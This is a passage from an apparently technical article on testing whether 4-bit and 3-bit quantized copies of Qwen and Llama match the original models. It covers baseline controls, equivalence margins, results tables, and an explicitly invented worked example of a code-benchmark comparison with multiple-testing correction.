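Kaplan ran each uncompressed model twice on every prompt and compared each altered version with the average of the two runs. Because both runs come from the same model, their average ratings should differ only by chance. For Qwen, they differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

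A second control used speculative decoding with a strict rule for accepting the small model's tokens. Under this rule, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's, so any difference in quality means the software has a bug. This control exposed two bugs during development. Qwen's rating was 0.05 points above the baseline, which is well within chance variation. Llama's was 0.14 points below, a small but significant difference that Kaplan couldn't explain.

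To check whether the test could detect a known harm, Kaplan skipped the later layers of Qwen for most of the computation. Two versions of this change had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier work. In this test they lost 1.07 and 1.67 points, so it detected both losses and ranked them correctly.

Kaplan fixed a margin of 0.3 points in advance. These are the changes in average rating after quantization:

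| Subject | Prompts | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 40 | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
| Short Python functions | 60 | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic | 40 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Chinese prose | 40 | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Harder maths and programming | 40 | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
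| All | 220 | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

Over all prompts, both 4-bit copies were equivalent to their originals and both 3-bit copies were clearly worse. The 4-bit copies' averages for each subject are all within the margin, but several of the intervals extend beyond it, so Kaplan goes too far in concluding that these copies were indistinguishable from the originals in every subject. Qwen's 4-bit copy was shown to be equivalent on prose, Python functions and arithmetic, but the results for Chinese and the harder problems were inconclusive. Llama's was shown to be equivalent only on arithmetic. The 3-bit copies were made without calibration data, so a calibrated 3-bit copy might do better.

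Only 13 of the 73 programming tasks had tests to run. The original Qwen model passed eight in its first baseline run and seven in its second, the 4-bit copy passed six, and the 3-bit copy passed two. If 10% of results flipped between the original and a copy, the interval on 13 tasks would extend 14 points to each side even if their scores tied, so these results can't show that the 4-bit copy matches its original on code.

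For the other 60 tasks, the verdict depends on Claude's reading of the code. Claude rated every answer that failed an objective check below 6, and when it rated an answer twice, the ratings usually matched. But it could still miss rare bugs that only extended tests expose. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on raw ratings from a language model, even one that agrees closely with people, because its biases can produce false findings. Comparing two baseline runs can't rule this out, because if compression changes the style of the answers, Claude may rate one style higher even when both programs are equally correct.

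### A full comparison for code

An advantage of code is that tests can replace the judge. Suppose a team wants to replace a 16-bit coding model with a 4-bit copy and has made three such copies, each with a different method. Before running anything, the team sets a margin of two points and decides to test only for losses. The numbers that follow are invented.

The team chooses 1,000 problems: the 164 in HumanEval+, the 378 in MBPP+, and 458 harder ones published after the model's training cutoff. The extended tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ catch more wrong programs. The newer problems reduce the risk that the model saw them in training, and they leave more room for scores to fall. Each model generates ten answers per problem with the same temperature, prompts, chat template, harness and serving software.

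The team runs the baseline twice and gets 58.5% and 58.7%. The difference is smaller than the standard error from sampling alone, about 0.3 points, so the two runs agree. The team also tests a 3-bit copy that is known to be worse. It loses 4.4 points, which shows that the test can detect a moderate loss.

The 4-bit copies need different low-level routines from the baseline, even in the same serving software. To check those routines, the team converts the best copy's rounded weights back to 16 bits and runs them the same way as the baseline. The score barely changes. A large change would have pointed to a software fault like the one Kübler and colleagues suspected when a 4-bit model lost 39 points.

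The team then averages the ten answers to each problem, using all 20 for the baseline, and subtracts the copy's average from the baseline's. The results for the best copy are:

| Problems | Number | Baseline | 4-bit copy | Loss in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 82.0% | 81.8% | 0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 71.0% | 70.7% | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 |
| New problems | 458 | 40.0% | 38.8% | 1.2 | −0.1 to 2.5 |
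| All | 1,000 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |

The differences on individual problems have a standard deviation of 16.6 points, so the standard error of the average difference over all 1,000 problems is 16.6/√1,000, or 0.52 points. The upper end of the 90% interval is 1.64 standard errors above the measured loss, at 1.6 points.

That limit is too low, because the team tried three copies and had three chances to pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction allows each copy an error rate of 0.05/3, which raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.13. The upper limit becomes 0.7 + 2.13 × 0.52 = 1.8 points. This is below two, so the copy passes. (The team could have avoided the correction by choosing the best copy on other problems and testing only that one here.)

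The team can conclude that the copy's pass rate on this mix of problems is less than two points below the original's. It can't call the copy lossless, because the results are also consistent with a loss of 1.5 points. It also can't claim a match on the new problems alone, where the interval extends to a loss of 2.5 points, beyond the two-point margin. If the true loss on those problems is 1.2 points, which is only 0.8 points inside the margin, the team would need about 2,700 new problems for an 80% chance of showing a match, even without the correction.

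The compressed copy would have failed the test on HumanEval+ alone, even though its measured loss was only 0.2 points. One answer per problem would also have been too few. If 12% of single answers changed between correct and incorrect, the standard error across all 1,000 problems would be 1.1 points and the corrected limit would be 3.0 points.

The whole comparison takes 70,000 programs, so the team should publish the results for every problem, along with its settings and software versions. Someone who cares about a one-point loss could then apply a stricter margin, which this copy would fail, and others could combine the results with their own. Patodiya published results for every problem, but none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with them for the benchmarks the claim relied on.

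### Dropping problems that never flip

The team could save money by leaving out problems whose results never change, as Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting a loss, but they acknowledge that this changes the size of the loss. If 500 of the team's 1,000 problems never flip, leaving them out doubles the loss from 0.7 to 1.4 points and its standard error from 0.52 to about 1.05. The evidence that the copy is worse is as strong as before, but the corrected upper limit is now 3.6 points. To keep the same standard, the team would have to double the margin to four points.

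Adding 1,000 problems that both models always solve would make a weak claim look strong. It would halve the loss and its interval, so the compressed model would pass easily without being any better. The mix of problems, like the margin, therefore needs to be fixed in advance.

It is also hard to predict which problems will never flip. In the test by Kübler and colleagues, about 14% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization were on questions they had dropped as stable. If the original model always solves a problem, a flip can only be from right to wrong. On HumanEval, a strong model always solves most of the stable problems, so dropping them would hide more losses than gains and make the compressed model look better than it is.

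As a compromise, the team could test a random fifth of the stable problems and count each of those results five times. It would then run 600 problems instead of 1,000, and its two-point margin would still apply to the full 1,000. The interval would be somewhat wider if any of the tested stable problems flipped, because each flip would count as five.
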